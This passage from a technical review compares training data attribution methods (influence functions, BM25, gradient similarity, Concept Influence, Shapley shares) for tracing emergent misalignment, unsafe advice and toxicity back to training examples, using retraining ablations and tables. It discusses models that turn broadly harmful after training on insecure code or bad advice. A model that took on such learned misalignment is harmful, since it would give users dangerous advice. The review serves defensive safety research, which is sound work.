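The ordinary training loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the loss is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), which compares the probability of the correct token with that of all other tokens together. Their slopes are

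$$\frac{d}{dp}\left(-\log p\right)=-\frac{1}{p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d}{dp}\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The first slope is the second multiplied by 1 − p. Since p depends on the weights in the same way in both cases, the gradients have the same relationship:

$$\nabla L_{\text{ordinary}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Suppose the token that states the function's value would contribute 10 to the document's score under the log-odds loss, and an irrelevant token would contribute 0.5. The model has learned the value and gives it a probability of 0.99, but it gives the irrelevant token only 0.2. Under the ordinary loss, the value token contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the irrelevant token contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is four times as much.

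This shrinking is useful in training because adjusting predictions that are already right does little to improve the model. But attribution usually happens after training, when the model is most confident about what it has learned.

The team changed the standard method in two ways, computing the gradients from the log-odds loss and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In the condition with distractors and 50 documents per fact, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01 with the standard method. The token change alone raised recall to 0.30, the loss change alone raised it to 0.35, and both together raised it to 1. Across six methods, making both changes raised average recall by 35 points (TrackStar) to 72 points (gradient similarity).

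For one document about a sorting rule, the ordinary loss scored the item names highest and ranked the document 1,499th out of 1,500. The log-odds loss scored the words naming the correct queue highest and ranked the document 12th.

The log-odds loss also helped in a retraining test on Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark. The team removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight seeds, and measured how much accuracy on the facts dropped. When the team removed the most documents, the log-odds loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity. This is stronger evidence than better recall because it measures the effect of removing the documents. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference here, so its large benefit in CATT may depend on how concentrated the evidence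 is.

The answers in CATT are single tokens, but reckless advice runs for several sentences, and its harmfulness may not depend on any ten of its tokens. Yu and colleagues mention emergent misalignment as a case where whole-document scores could mislead investigators, but they did not test it. An investigator would also have to choose how many tokens to keep without knowing the true sources.

### Training with and without the evidence

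Most of what a model learns from ordinary text could have come from many sources, unlike CATT's invented facts, which could have only one. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore retrained their models without the suspected sentences before testing any attribution method. They trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

The experiment tested four grammatical patterns that seemed likely to depend on particular training sentences. These included reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself" rather than "herself", and words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. In the largest run, removing the sentences with negation-dependent words lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. With enough training data, removal lowered accuracy on three of the four patterns to the level of guessing or below.

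Deleting related sentences had surprisingly little effect on factual accuracy. For each fact the model had learned, the team deleted all sentences that mentioned both of the fact's two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. It also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions. Accuracy on the 601 facts with enough support in the main corpus fell from 18.8% to 15.1%. In a second model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on 3,221 facts fell from 20.5% to 17.3%.

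The small net change is made up of larger gains and losses. The first model got about 113 of the 601 facts right (18.8%). The model trained without the matching sentences got 52 of these wrong, but it must have gotten about 30 others right that the first model missed. Some gains came from removing competing answers. For instance, with most mentions of Warsaw gone, the model correctly chose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the gains and losses may also be noise, because the team used a single seed.

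Even so, more than half of the known facts survived the deletion of the sentences matched to them, including about 60% in the Wikipedia model. The filter may have missed some alternative names, and the model may have inferred some answers from related facts or guessed a common one. An investigator who found these sentences with a word search and called them the necessary source would have been wrong about most of the facts, even though a fact about two named entities should be one of the easiest things to trace by matching words.

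The team then tested whether attribution methods could find the deleted sentences, using only the cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. It scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The middle column of the table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property, for the best of three gradient methods.

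| Property | Best gradient method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, main corpus | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

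K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction, did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

BM25's mixed record largely reflects how the two sentences in each test differ. The reflexive sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so BM25 just has to find sentences containing "himself". For a fact, subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only "France", and BM25 returns sentences about France that may never mention Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when the team scored only the correct sentence.

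Most of the other sentences K-FAC ranked highly for grammar were related to the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Dividing each gradient by its length gives a single name more weight when the text is very short. Sentences with one entity may still have contributed by making an answer more familiar to the model, but the team did not test their effect separately.

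### Gradients that follow the answer format

Gradient methods use no list of matching words. To test whether they measure what an example teaches, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the task from the form of the answer. They rewrote five sets of questions, including school mathematics, science and general knowledge, in seven answer formats each. Some formats required a true or false answer, others a choice from four options, and one an answer in JSON, a structured data format. Any two of the resulting 35 datasets could share a task, a type of format, both or neither.

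The team calculated the gradient of the answer for 64 examples from each dataset and measured how closely the gradients from different datasets pointed in the same direction. Because individual gradients are noisy, it corrected the average similarity between datasets A and B for how much the examples within each dataset agreed with each other:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c(A,A)\,c(B,B)}}$$

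For example, if the average similarity is 0.04 between two datasets and 0.1 within each, the corrected value is 0.4. The examples may therefore be much less similar than the corrected value suggests.

Datasets with different tasks but the same type of answer format had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. Datasets with the same questions but different types of answer format had a similarity near 0, about the same as datasets that shared neither. The pattern held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining through later stages of training.

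Gradient scores can therefore also follow surface form, even when the shared form is a type of answer rather than a set of words. The same bias appeared in data already selected by LESS, an existing method that ranks fine-tuning examples by how similar their gradients are to those of a target set. When the target was a multiple-choice test, examples with a letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the original pool. When the target's answers included step-by-step reasoning, examples with such reasoning were 2.4 times as common.

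Most of the answers in these experiments were a single word or letter, which leaves little content for a gradient to reflect, so longer answers might give a different result. The team also measured plain gradient similarity, without a correction like TrackStar's. Format is sometimes part of what an example teaches, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on examples in the right format often improves test scores.

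If a model's harmful answers are all bulleted lists, a gradient search may return harmless bulleted lists. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a search for gradients similar to those of harmful data returned lists, bullet points and math questions. An investigator can check for this by rewriting the harmful answers as paragraphs and running the search again. If the top documents change completely, the first ranking probably depended on the format.

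### How far the methods agree

If word matching and gradient scores usually picked the same documents, an investigator could use the faster one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested this with 12 methods of four kinds. The methods compared gradients, the model's internal activity, the output of separate text-comparison models, or shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models.

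Full rankings from the four kinds of method had little in common. The researchers also tried an easier test, which used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only methods of the same kind consistently predicted each other correctly more than 75% of the time. Across kinds, only word matching and the text-comparison models exceeded 65%. This test can overstate agreement because it fits the prediction to each query separately, so even a perfectly reversed ranking can count as predictable.

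Even gradient methods disagreed with each other. Gradient similarity rankings with and without a curvature correction were almost uncorrelated, although each could predict many of the other's pairwise choices. Two investigators who both used gradients could therefore name different documents.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the top documents in 60 comparisons. BM25 often matched repeated instructions, such as a template for giving the model a persona. Gradients and internal activity more often grouped examples by how the assistant behaved. They sometimes placed refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, though the two share no subject. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that word overlap alone may be a weak basis for attribution when the training is meant to teach behavior.

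They did not retrain any model without the top documents, so their results show that the methods disagree but not which one is right. The disagreement makes it risky to shortlist candidates with BM25 before calculating gradients, a shortcut that also biased the results when Grosse and colleagues tried it. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company could do this to clear a dataset, for example.

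### From facts and grammar to harmful behavior

Tests on facts and grammar are most informative when a method fails them. A method that cannot find 50 documents about an invented function among a few thousand is unlikely to find the cause of a less clearly defined behavior. The conditions that caused problems in CATT are also common in harmful data. The 6,000 insecure coding tasks that misaligned GPT-4o were variations on the same lesson, and a developer's safety data contains many examples that resemble harmful requests.

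Success on these tests is harder to carry over to harmful behavior. A fact has a short correct answer, and a dataset can label the sentences that state it, but nobody can label the sentences that state recklessness. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that seemed to depend on particular sentences, yet most of the facts still survived deletion. A broad disposition probably depends even less on any particular sentence.

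In a test closer to harmful behavior, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and used similar unsafe examples as queries. In a second version, the harmless data included safe refusals of harmful requests, which developers often add to make models safer. The scores below are averages over several unsafe datasets, and a score of 1 means every unsafe example ranked above every safe one. WildGuard is a language model trained to recognize unsafe text, and the other methods used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

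| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Adding refusals hurt all three attribution methods, which misidentified many of them as unsafe examples. A refusal and an unsafe answer may respond to the same request, so they share a subject and much of their wording, but they train the model to behave in opposite ways. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples would remove some of the data that makes the model safer. BM25 made the same kind of error with the leaflet that warned against stopping insulin.

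WildGuard avoided most of these errors because it classifies text as safe or unsafe. It does not estimate whether the text changed the model, so it would probably not flag the lists of numbers that transmitted misalignment from one model to another.

An imperfect ranking can still be useful. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the models, the models became safer. But their queries came from the same collections as the hidden examples, so the harmful answers resembled the data that caused them. Emergent misalignment lacks that resemblance, because an investigator has to trace violent advice back to insecure code.

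## Retraining without the suspected data

A retraining ablation tests whether the examples a method ranks highly affect the behavior. The choice of comparisons matters as much as the deletion, because a badly designed ablation can make harmless data look responsible.

### Designing a fair ablation

The investigator should choose the removal list before retraining. Someone who tries many lists and reports only the one with the largest drop is likely to mistake noise for an effect. In the invented case of the reckless medical advice, runs on identical data had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so an average over five runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the developer tested 20 lists that had no effect, the lowest of the 20 averages would tend to fall about 2.5 points below the true rate. Repeating the removal that produced the lowest average with new seeds would expose the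 mistake.

The control is to remove a random set of equal size from the same kind of data. If removing the top-ranked examples lowers the rate of harmful behavior more than this does, the ranking is better than chance. But a ranking can pass that test merely by picking out text that is obviously harmful or that repeats the model's words. The experiment therefore also needs a second comparison set of the same size, chosen by word matching or by a classifier trained to recognize harmful text. If removing that set lowers the rate just as much, the influence scores are no improvement on the simpler method.

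Deleting data also shortens training. With 5,900 examples and 16 examples per step, removing a fifth of the data reduces a run from 369 steps to 295. The shorter run alone could lower the rate of harmful behavior, since Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear only late in one of their runs. The investigator can restore the missing steps by repeating the remaining examples or adding harmless text. Neither correction is perfect, because repetition gives the remaining examples more weight and harmless text dilutes them.

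The prompts used to measure the final rate should differ from those used to produce the queries. Otherwise the ranking may favor examples that affect only a few questions, and the result will look more general than it is.

It also helps to measure unrelated behaviors. Rosser and colleagues tried to remove everyday habits from an Olmo 3 model. Retraining without one list of suspected data, chosen with a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity), seemed to stop the model from citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism. But the retrained model also resembled the untuned model on every other behavior. The fine-tuning had largely failed to turn it into an assistant, so the habit had disappeared along with the other assistant behaviors.

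Retraining takes a lot of computation. Rosser and colleagues spent more time and money on it than on any of their attribution methods. According to Jiao and colleagues, even approximating the effect of leaving out one example at a time requires hundreds of training runs.

### Training on the suspects alone

Training a model on only the suspected examples tests whether they are enough to produce the behavior, but it also removes the other data they were originally mixed with. Three hundred reckless answers might corrupt a model trained on nothing else but have little effect among thousands of careful ones.

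The number of training steps matters even more in this experiment, because the sets are small. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo and colleagues found that 1% of their bad-advice data was too little to cause much misalignment. But 1% is 59 examples, or about four steps, and their training procedure gradually increased the step size over the first ten steps. When they repeated the examples to match the length of a full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment that the whole dataset did, while the least influential 1% barely raised the rate. The original result therefore depended as much on the length of training as on the data.

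### Unequal effects of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, ran the most thorough of these ablations on emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. Most of their experiments used an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about a single subject (careers, cars or education). Before fine-tuning, a judge considered more than 95% of the model's answers aligned.

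To build the query, the researchers took the misaligned model's answers to their 44 test questions and weighted each answer's gradient by its judge score minus the average score for that question. For three answers to a question with scores of 1, 1 and 7, the average is 3 and the weights are −2, −2 and +4. The weights sum to zero, so features that all the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel out. This should reduce the bias toward shared format that affects plain gradient similarity.

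The team ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, the approximate influence function, and with gradient similarity. The rival was WildGuard, the safety classifier. WildGuard labeled all the bad advice unsafe, but the probabilities behind its labels varied enough to rank the examples. For the career advice, removing 20% of the data had these effects:

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
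| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

The five-point fall is modest but probably not seed noise. If these runs varied as much as those in the invented example, the difference between two twelve-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The true standard error may be somewhat larger, because the twelve runs shared four initializations and three data orders. The rise of almost ten points is even harder to attribute to chance, which also would not explain why the two lists moved the rate in opposite directions.

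Training on small selections produced larger differences. One choice of 5% of the examples gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another only 20%. Paulo and colleagues also ranked the data by influence, divided it into tenths and trained a separate model on each. The most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points above a random tenth's, and the least influential about 20 points below. The rates in between mostly followed the ranking, so the influence scores were informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

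Some of this difference may reflect how well each model learned the narrow task. A model trained on the full career data gave bad career advice about 95% of the time, compared with just under 80% for a model trained on the least influential fifth. Examples that teach bad career advice less effectively may also spread less harm to other subjects.

The team checked several simpler explanations. Repeating examples to keep the number of steps constant made almost no difference to the removal results. Neither an example's length nor the model's loss on it predicted its effect well. Removal produced the same pattern in the car and education data. EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity, which takes much less computation.

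The main experiments used the same questions for the queries and the final test. When the team built the queries from half of the questions and tested on all 44, the results were much the same, though half of the test questions had still been used in the queries. In a stricter check, the team divided the questions into three groups: everyday advice, the model's worldview, and safety. Rankings built from one group also predicted misalignment on the other two, only slightly less well than on their own group. The scores evidently reflected something broader than the answers to particular questions.

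It is unclear what makes an example influential. One of the most influential answers told a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have been "working undercover for an intelligence agency". One of the least influential recommended a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Overconfidence and wrongness correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence.

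### Detecting bad data and reducing harm

The main experiment used only bad advice, so it was a poor test of a classifier that separates good advice from bad. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated it with an equal mixture of the two. Given one example of each, WildGuard would rank the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time, and EK-FAC would do so 91.7% of the time. But removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%, even though WildGuard's selection contained more bad advice.

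Rosser and colleagues got a very different result with their equal mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations. They removed half of the documents with each method:

| Method | Financial advice left | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
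| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |

EK-FAC was hardly better than random removal and much worse than the judge.

The size of the removal probably explains part of the conflict. Rosser and colleagues deleted as many documents as there were bad ones, so a perfect detector could remove every bad document. If 20% of an equal mixture of good and bad advice is removed, bad advice still makes up 37.5% of the rest even when every deleted example is bad, so it matters which bad examples remain. A developer who can delete everything suspicious may do best with a good classifier, while influence scores are more useful when the harmful data is too large or too valuable to remove completely.

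That does not explain why EK-FAC did worse than the activity method, even though the activity method left more of the financial advice in place. The query may have mattered, since Paulo and colleagues contrasted aligned and misaligned answers to the same question. In both experiments, however, the method that found more of the bad data did not always produce the less harmful model, so measuring detection accuracy is a poor substitute for retraining.

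### Different models, different lists

Paulo and colleagues repeated the career, car and education experiments on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All ten became misaligned. In every model, removing the most influential fifth of the data led to a lower rate of misalignment than removing the least influential fifth, though the gap was often smaller than in Olmo. For most models, the gap was larger than the one WildGuard produced.

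The rankings of examples by influence differed between models. For the car advice, most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. For the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so seed noise explains only part of the difference between models.

When the team removed examples from Olmo's training data using scores from Qwen or Llama, the misalignment rate usually moved in the expected direction, but less than with Olmo's own scores. Removal lists did not consistently transfer better between models from the same family than between models from different families. A list that reduces misalignment in one model may therefore reduce it much less in that model's successor, even if the training data stays the same.

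BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the answers, so given the same answers and documents, it returns the same list for every model. If two models respond differently to the same examples, no single list can be best for both.

### Scoring examples against a trait

An ordinary influence function estimates how training examples affect the probability of particular answers. If the answer is a threat that mentions tax law, documents about tax law may score highly. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by replacing the answer with a direction inside the model that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

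At each layer, a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction $v$, which is another list of the same length, along which the activations tend to move when the trait is present. This resembles the steering vectors used to study subliminal learning. Multiplying the two lists together number by number and adding up the results gives the strength of the trait, $f_v=v\cdot a$. Concept Influence puts this number into the influence formula in place of the loss on an answer:

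$$I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

The minus sign, which the paper leaves out, makes the score positive when training on example z strengthens the trait.

In one test, a model advised someone seeking revenge to use a weapon, and its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by theme and calculated which groups had the most influence. Standard influence functions ranked themes such as legal terms, tax relief and food highly. Concept Influence ranked historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly, and their influence came mostly from the harmful half of the data. This is a single query, but it illustrates how an answer's incidental content can distort a ranking.

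### From Concept Influence to persona vectors

Concept Influence takes about as much computation as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues showed that successive approximations of it give two faster methods. One, projection difference, comes from earlier work at Anthropic on persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits.

The derivation starts by separating each gradient into two parts. Let $J_q$ record how the activations on the query respond to each weight, and $J_z$ the same for the training example. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations rather than the weights. The chain rule gives $\nabla f_v=J_q^{\top}v$ and $\nabla L(z)=J_z^{\top}g$. Leaving out the curvature, as gradient similarity does, turns the score into

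$$I_v(z)\approx -v^{\top}J_qJ_z^{\top}g$$

The matrix $J_qJ_z^{\top}$ describes how far a change learned from the training example carries over to the query. The next approximation replaces it with the identity matrix, as if every change carried over perfectly, which leaves $-v\cdot g$.

Since training moves against the gradient, $-g$ is the direction in which the example pushes the activations. The last step estimates this push by comparing the activations on the training answer $y$ with those on the answer $y'$ that the model would have given to the same prompt $x$:

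$$\text{projection difference}=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

This step is plausible but unproven, because the two sides might not be proportional in a real network. Leaving out the model's own answer gives a simpler score, $v\cdot a(x,y)$, which the paper calls the vector filter.

The vector filter ranks training examples by their own scores, while projection difference first subtracts the score of the model's own answer, which can change the ranking. Suppose one training example is a villain's speech, written at a user's request. It scores 10 along the "evil" direction, but the model's own version would score 9.4. Another is advice telling a diabetic to skip insulin. It scores 7, while the model's own careful answer scores 4. The vector filter ranks the speech first, 10 to 7, but projection difference ranks the insulin advice first, 3 to 0.6, because training on it would change the model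 more.

The vector filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, projection difference took 142 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to calculate the inverse Hessian. The two faster methods can also work on the original model, so a developer could screen data before training on it.

### Retraining with Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring ones, and retrained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A judge then scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy.

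Concept Influence separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones better than standard influence functions did, and removing the examples it ranked highest reduced the traits more. This held for all four datasets, although the paper's abstract describes the performance only as comparable. Training on a small selection of the data could also produce a stronger trait than training on all of it. Kowal and colleagues report that the Qwen model had an evil score of about 1% after training on the full insecure code dataset, but about 10% after training on only the most influential 10% to 20%.

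The faster methods did well when the training data resembled the test. On opinions and medical advice, they beat standard influence functions at finding the data that made the Qwen model more evil. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. In one of these examples, the answer doubles a number that it should have halved. A mistake like this doesn't look evil, so the activations it produces may be far from the "evil" direction, even if training on many such mistakes moves the model that way. The faster methods discard information about how training on one kind of text changes behavior on another, which an investigator needs to trace emergent misalignment.

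The methods also ranked the examples differently. Scores from the three methods that use a trait direction generally agreed more with each other than the two fast methods agreed with influence functions. An investigator who uses a persona vector may therefore be measuring which examples display the trait rather than which ones cause it.

The team also tried ordinary data from OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training a Qwen2 model on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. A model trained only on the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest also scored 67 on instruction following, with an evil score of 0.8.

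The saving in data is impressive, but safety improved by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. A model trained on less data also stays closer to the original, which was less evil, so crediting the ranking with this improvement would require a comparison with a random 5% of the data.

These experiments compared Concept Influence with standard influence functions, projection difference and the vector filter, but not with a harmfulness classifier. Half of each emergent misalignment dataset was harmless, and in this kind of mixture the classifier WildGuard came close to matching influence scores. A classifier might therefore have done as well as Concept Influence on the medical advice, though probably not on the insecure code or the mathematics.

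### Toxic and unsafe text

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues tested whether influence functions could clean up pretraining data. They looked at toxic language, which is easier to recognize than a bad disposition. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, removed the sequences with the most influence on toxic answers, and trained it again. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half reduced it by 33% but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

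Coalson and colleagues then made three changes and named the resulting method IF-Guide. They subtracted each example's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, so that common words would not dominate the scores. They scored individual tokens rather than whole documents. Finally, they kept the worst 2% of tokens in the data and penalized the model for predicting them, instead of deleting them.

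The table gives results for a model with a billion parameters. The toxicity rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The perplexity figures are for ordinary web text.

| Method | Toxicity rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Filter for banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Filter using a toxicity classifier | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| DPO (training on human preferences) | 43.3% | 19.1 |
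| RAD (steering the model as it writes) | 13.8% | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most, but it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. It also differs from the filters in both how it selects text and what it does with that text, since it penalizes the text instead of deleting it. A model trained to avoid the tokens on a banned-word list might also have become much less toxic.

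When both methods were used to delete training data, a simple list of banned words apparently did better than standard influence scores. In the smaller model, the banned-word filter lowered the toxicity rate from 56% to 39%, a fall of about 30%. Influence scores achieved a similar fall only when half of the data was removed. The conditions were not identical, since Coalson and colleagues replaced the text that the filters removed with clean text. The classifier that measured toxicity had also learned mostly from explicit language, which favors a word list.

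Influence scores from one small model worked almost as well here for training larger models, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that lists of bad advice transferred imperfectly between models. Scores may be more consistent across models for toxic language because the harm is in the words themselves.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) present a method called DABUF in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. It uses gradient similarity to find training examples that resemble known unsafe ones. The researchers compared DABUF with WildGuard, Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation tool, text embeddings and a gradient-based detector called GradSafe. They also retrained models without the 100 highest-scoring examples. They object that moderation classifiers take a lot of computation to train and recognize only the categories of harm that their designers chose.

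A revised version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, reduces the noise that neutral words in an unsafe answer add to the comparison, a problem that also appeared in the CATT tests. This improved the detection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and of gender bias. Coalson and colleagues scored tokens separately because of the same noise.

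### The missing test of word matching

None of these studies tested n-gram matching or BM25 as an alternative way to find the source of harmful behavior. Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores with a safety classifier, a set of ratings, training loss and length. Kowal and colleagues criticize standard influence functions for favoring shared words and cite BM25's success at tracing facts, but they did not test it themselves. Pan and colleagues used no lexical method. Jiao and colleagues used BM25 in their other tasks but left it out of their search for unsafe examples.

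The closest substitute is the banned-word filter that Coalson and colleagues used. But that filter relies on a fixed list of offensive words, so it would miss dangerous medical advice that is politely worded. An investigator who matches n-grams starts instead from what the model wrote.

Jiao and colleagues compared BM25 with gradient similarity as ways to choose pretraining data that would make a one-billion-parameter model more capable. In the later of two training stages, data chosen by either method led to an average score of 50.26 on seven tests, compared with 49.83 for random data, but gradient similarity took eleven times as much computation as BM25. When they chose fine-tuning data for three other tests, neither method reliably beat random selection. These results concern general ability rather than harm, but they show that gradient methods do not always outperform lexical ones.

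Word matching might even work to some extent on the bad career advice. Paulo and colleagues print the ten most influential answers and the ten least influential. Six of the most influential contain "only", "solely" or "exclusively", as in advice to "focus solely on mastering HTML and CSS", and none of the least influential do. This fits the correlation with overconfidence. But twenty examples from the two extremes are a small sample, and a word list drawn up after reading them would need to be tested on new data.

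Searching for the words of the harmful answers could easily miss this pattern. Many of the test questions are about burning oil, scuba diving or swallowed batteries, while the training data is about careers. BM25 would give "scuba" far more weight than "only" because "scuba" would rarely appear in the training examples. The resulting list might be no better than random, but nobody has done the retraining needed to find out.

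The evidence that influence scores can find consequential examples is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so better than a word search. These ablations also don't support blaming a document for a harmful behavior because it shares phrases with the model's answers, since the researchers never removed examples chosen by matching words.

The missing experiment would be easy to add to the existing ones. Using the same career advice and misaligned answers, a team could rank the examples with BM25, which takes almost no computation, then remove the top 20% and train twelve more models. If the rate stayed near 45%, overlap would have done worse than influence scores, which had a small success. If it fell to 40%, the gradient-based scores would have shown no advantage over a word search.

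## When examples act together

Every ranking in these ablations gives each training example a single number. That number could mislead because the effect of removing an example depends on what else is in the training data. This would be true even if a developer measured the number exactly, by retraining without each example in turn and using enough seeds to average out the noise.

### Two invented cases

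In one invented case, a developer suspects two blogs that give much the same reckless medical advice. In another, one file teaches a model to answer as a character called Dr. Bold, and a second file describes Dr. Bold as a doctor who tells patients to ignore dose limits. The developer trains models on every combination and averages the behavior rate over seeds:

| Suspected sources in the training data | Reckless answers, two blogs | Reckless answers, Dr. Bold |
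|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Only the first | 40% | 2% |
| Only the second | 40% | 2% |
| Both | 42% | 40% |

Removing one blog lowers the rate by 2 points, which a comparison of five runs with the blog and five without would probably fail to detect. Removing both lowers it by 40 points. A developer who tested the blogs one at a time would probably conclude that neither matters, although together they cause nearly all the reckless advice. The blogs are redundant because the model can learn the same behavior from either one. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that leaving out one example removes only its unique information, while the information it shares with other examples stays in the data.

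The Dr. Bold files show synergy, since neither has any effect without the other. Removing either one lowers the rate by 38 points, which is the whole increase. Two investigators who each tested one file could both report that they had found the source of all the harm, and their effects would add up to 76 points, twice the actual increase.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) found both patterns in a standard collection of small photographs. Near-identical training pictures were redundant, while some pairs of pictures from different classes were synergistic, because the model needed both to learn the boundary between the classes.

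Fixed scores for each source cannot describe either invented case. If each source always contributed the same amount, the two single-source rates would add up to the same total as the rates with neither source and with both. The totals are 80 and 44 for the blogs, and 4 and 42 for Dr. Bold. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. Anyone who calculates influence, TracIn or TRAK scores once and adds them up to predict the effects of different removals assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is present.

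### Shapley shares

The Shapley share, introduced by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley in the early 1950s, divides a total among contributors that affect one another. The calculation adds the sources one at a time in random order and averages the change each one makes. A blog raises the rate by 38 points if added first and by 2 if added second, so each blog's share is 20. A Dr. Bold file adds nothing if added first and 38 points if added second, so its share is 19. The shares always add up to the full increase, which is 40 points for the blogs and 38 for the Dr. Bold files.

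For d sources, let $v(S)$ be the behavior rate after training with the set S of them. The share of source i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the sources in S arrive before i.

This shows how to divide the credit or blame, which matters to someone deciding how much to pay each data provider. It does not predict what any particular removal would do. The shares of 20 and 19 are almost the same, but the developer has to remove both blogs to stop the reckless advice, whereas removing one of the Dr. Bold files is enough.

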